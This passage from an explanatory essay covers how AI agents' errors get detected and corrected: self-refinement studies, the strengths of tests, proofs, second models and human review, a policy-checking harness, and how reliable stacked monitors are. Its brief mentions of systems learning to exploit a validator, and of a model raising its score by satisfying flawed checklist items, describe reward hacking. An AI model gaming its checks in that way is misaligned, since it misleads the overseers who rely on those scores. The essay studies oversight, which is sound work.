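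However, the checklist can reveal part of the answer as well as direct attention. Language models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers then reviewed and revised them, so an item can name a point that the answer should make. A law student would get similar help from learning that the examiner expects a discussion of self-defence. In the loop, the checklist supplies a missing reference value as well as a better comparison. The strict score also makes small shortcomings look large. An answer with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent items has only a 35% chance of passing, because it must meet all ten.

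Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, studied how a solver responds to nearly perfect feedback. The solver had up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake with access to the correct answer and often a full solution, and a filter hid the final answer from the solver. The loop ended as soon as the solver was correct, so the solver could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

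Five solvers, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers estimated how accurate each would have been if it had used all the good feedback. Even the best solvers finished 15 to 25 points below their estimates on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points below them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

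The researchers examined the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, still hadn't solved on four of the nine tasks. Another model classified between 63% and 100% of these failures as "feedback resistance" and most of the rest as the result of faulty feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of these classifications. "Resistance" may be too strong a word, since the category also covers a model that accepts the criticism but can't carry out the step it describes.

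On multiple-choice questions, though, some solvers kept returning to one or two options after being told those options were wrong. With four options, a solver that ruled out each rejected one would reach the right answer by the fourth attempt. When the harness generated 25 new answers and discarded those the solver had already tried, accuracy rose but still fell short of the target. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between getting stuck and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions.

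Strong models in *RefineBench* failed mostly because they did not know what the answer should contain, while those in *Feedback Friction* had a diagnosis of their errors and still failed on some problems. A better sensor would help much more with the first kind of failure than with the second.

A model can correct an error without detecting it. In Li's comparison, a Claude model detected 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%. Even if it repaired every error it detected, it must have corrected about a fifth of the others, perhaps by answering again. A misleading diagnosis can also be worse than none. When the models received their own guesses about where the error was, Claude's correction rate fell to 12.8% and GPT-3.5's fell from 26.8% to 15.5%.

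These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how many problems current models can solve. Newer results show that self-review can sometimes help. For instance, Qwen 3.8 Max improved its score on rebus puzzles by reviewing its own answers, which a model can partly check against the picture.

### Tests, proofs, second models and people

An outside sensor helps only if it registers the difference that matters. The main options miss different things.

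| Sensor | What it registers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Wrong results on the inputs tried | Other inputs, and requirements without a test |
| Formal proof | Any violation of a written specification, within the cases the proof covers | Mistakes in the specification, and facts outside it |
| A second model | Faults in reasoning and writing, without a formal specification | Errors it shares with the agent, and facts neither can access |
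| Human review | Whether the result serves its purpose | Faults in work too long or technical to follow, and facts the reviewer lacks |

Suppose the agent repairing the hotel's booking program treats every fourth year as a leap year. Tests with stays in 2028 and 2032 pass, but the program will be wrong in 2100, which is not a leap year. An attempt to prove the program correct for all dates would expose the mistake if the specification contains the right calendar rule, but the proof will succeed if the specification repeats the mistake. A second model can probably state the rule about 2100 but may not apply it when checking the program. The hotel's manager may also overlook 2100, but might notice that the bills omit a new tourist tax missing from the specification.

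*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these sensors. A language model reads a company's written policy and turns its rules into small checking programs. In the strictest version, the model also writes a specification in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer checks step by step, and proves that each program matches its rule. People then need to review only the specification.

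While the agent works, a copy of its model extracts the facts that the programs need. If a program finds a violation, the harness returns the agent to an earlier point with an explanation. The harness checks actions that would change a record before they run, and gives up after five failed corrections. On telecom tasks in tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, these checks raised the share of tasks that Qwen3 30B completed from 32% to 87%. The proofs don't cover the extraction of facts, so a program can run correctly and still approve a state that the model has misread.

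A second model can check an agent's work without a specification, but adding more models helps less if their errors are correlated. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that such agents may all make the same mistake, and that systems can learn to exploit a validator.

None of these sensors is enough to evaluate the headline from its text alone. Someone has to show it to visitors and count the signups.

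### Who checks the checker?

Adding more monitors of the same kind soon helps very little, even though each monitor can make mistakes and so seems to need a monitor of its own. Suppose 5% of an agent's errors escape every monitor built on a similar model, and each monitor independently misses 20% of the rest. One monitor lets through 24% of the errors, two let through 8.8%, three 5.8% and four 5.2%. If each monitor also independently rejects 5% of good work by mistake, four together reject about 19%. A different kind of sensor could catch some of the 5% of errors that they all miss.

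The regress matters less when the checker is much simpler than the work it checks. A proof checker applies the same fixed rules to every step, so people who trust that one small program have reason to trust the many proofs it accepts. Liu makes a related distinction between rules that an agent has to remember and checks that run outside it. A script that blocks the deletion of files without a verified backup works even if the agent has forgotten the rule. The script can still contain a bug, but people can inspect it once instead of inspecting every decision the agent makes.

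A company can also measure a checker's reliability without adding a permanent monitor above it. An auditor could pick 300 approved invoices at random and find out whether the goods arrived. If the goods arrived for all 300, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of approvals are wrong. It would have to repeat the audit when the suppliers, the agent or the checker changed, because the result applies only to invoices like those sampled.

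Each of these methods still relies on someone to decide what counts as correct, and that person can be wrong. Lee and colleagues asked experts with doctorates to review 854 checklist items from 100 problems, and the experts judged 33 inappropriate. A model that revises its answer to satisfy one of those 33 items raises its score without necessarily improving the answer.
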